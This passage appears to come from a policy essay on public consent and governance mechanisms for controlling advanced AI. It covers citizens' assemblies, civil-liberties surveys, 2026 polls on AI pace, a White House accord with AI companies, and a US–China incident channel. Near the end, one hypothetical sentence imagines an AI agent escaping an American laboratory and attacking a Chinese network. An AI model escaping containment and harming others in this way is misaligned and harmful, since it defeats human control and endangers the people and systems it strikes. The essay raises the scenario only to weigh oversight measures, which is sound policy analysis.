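Cremer and Kemp want more democratic ways of assessing risk. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly shows that ordinary people can handle a difficult subject. Its 99 members spent five weekends on abortion law, and their recommendations led to a referendum. Such a body would be too slow to decide when to use the option, but it could help set the conditions for its use in advance.

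In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Buchanan and Keohane proposed that a government wanting to attack before a threat materialised should accept an impartial review afterwards and face a penalty if its evidence proved false. Applied to a dangerous technology, this would discourage governments from exaggerating a threat to justify using the option, although it might also make an honest government hesitate.

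### What the public says it would accept

In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Marcella Alsan and colleagues used representative surveys of more than 370,000 people in 15 countries to study whether people would trade civil liberties for safety during the pandemic. The questions covered giving up some of one's own rights, relaxing privacy protections and suspending democratic procedures. Many people were willing, especially if they were worried about their health, but poorer respondents were less willing. Willingness declined as the pandemic went on and then levelled off. It also changed when researchers gave people new information.

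American opinion followed a similar path after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That month, 55 per cent of respondents told the Pew Research Center that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. By 2011, only 40 per cent said so. The public is therefore most likely to consent to strong measures just after a disaster, when those measures are most likely to be badly designed.

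In a September 2026 AP-NORC Center survey, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said "about right" and 8 per cent said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

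Neither answer amounts to consent to a particular power. Unlike the pandemic surveys, the poll did not ask people to choose between human control of AI and something they would lose by it. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down AI systems. That question is closer to the subject, but a respondent might want companies to have an off switch without wanting a cabinet secretary to control it.

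### The White House Accord and the US–China dialogue

In mid-September 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government wanted a slowdown in AI development. Trump rejected it for fear of losing ground to China, and China called it a "Cold War tactic", in the words of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Within two weeks, both governments had agreed to something much more modest than a slowdown.

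On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

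The accord could improve detection if the auditors are independent and see models before release. But it gives nobody the authority to order a stop and names no event that would trigger one. A company could also withdraw as soon as keeping its promises hurt its business. On its own, the accord doesn't create an option of control, although its auditors might supply evidence for a law that did.

The United States and China reached their understanding on 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. According to Axios, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The agreement does not limit AI development or include a way to verify such a limit.

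An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent that had escaped from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese network. Officials might also use it to arrange the joint trial of chip monitoring that any later limit would need. But a channel does not guarantee that the other government will talk. The two countries already had a military hotline in February 2023, yet after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.
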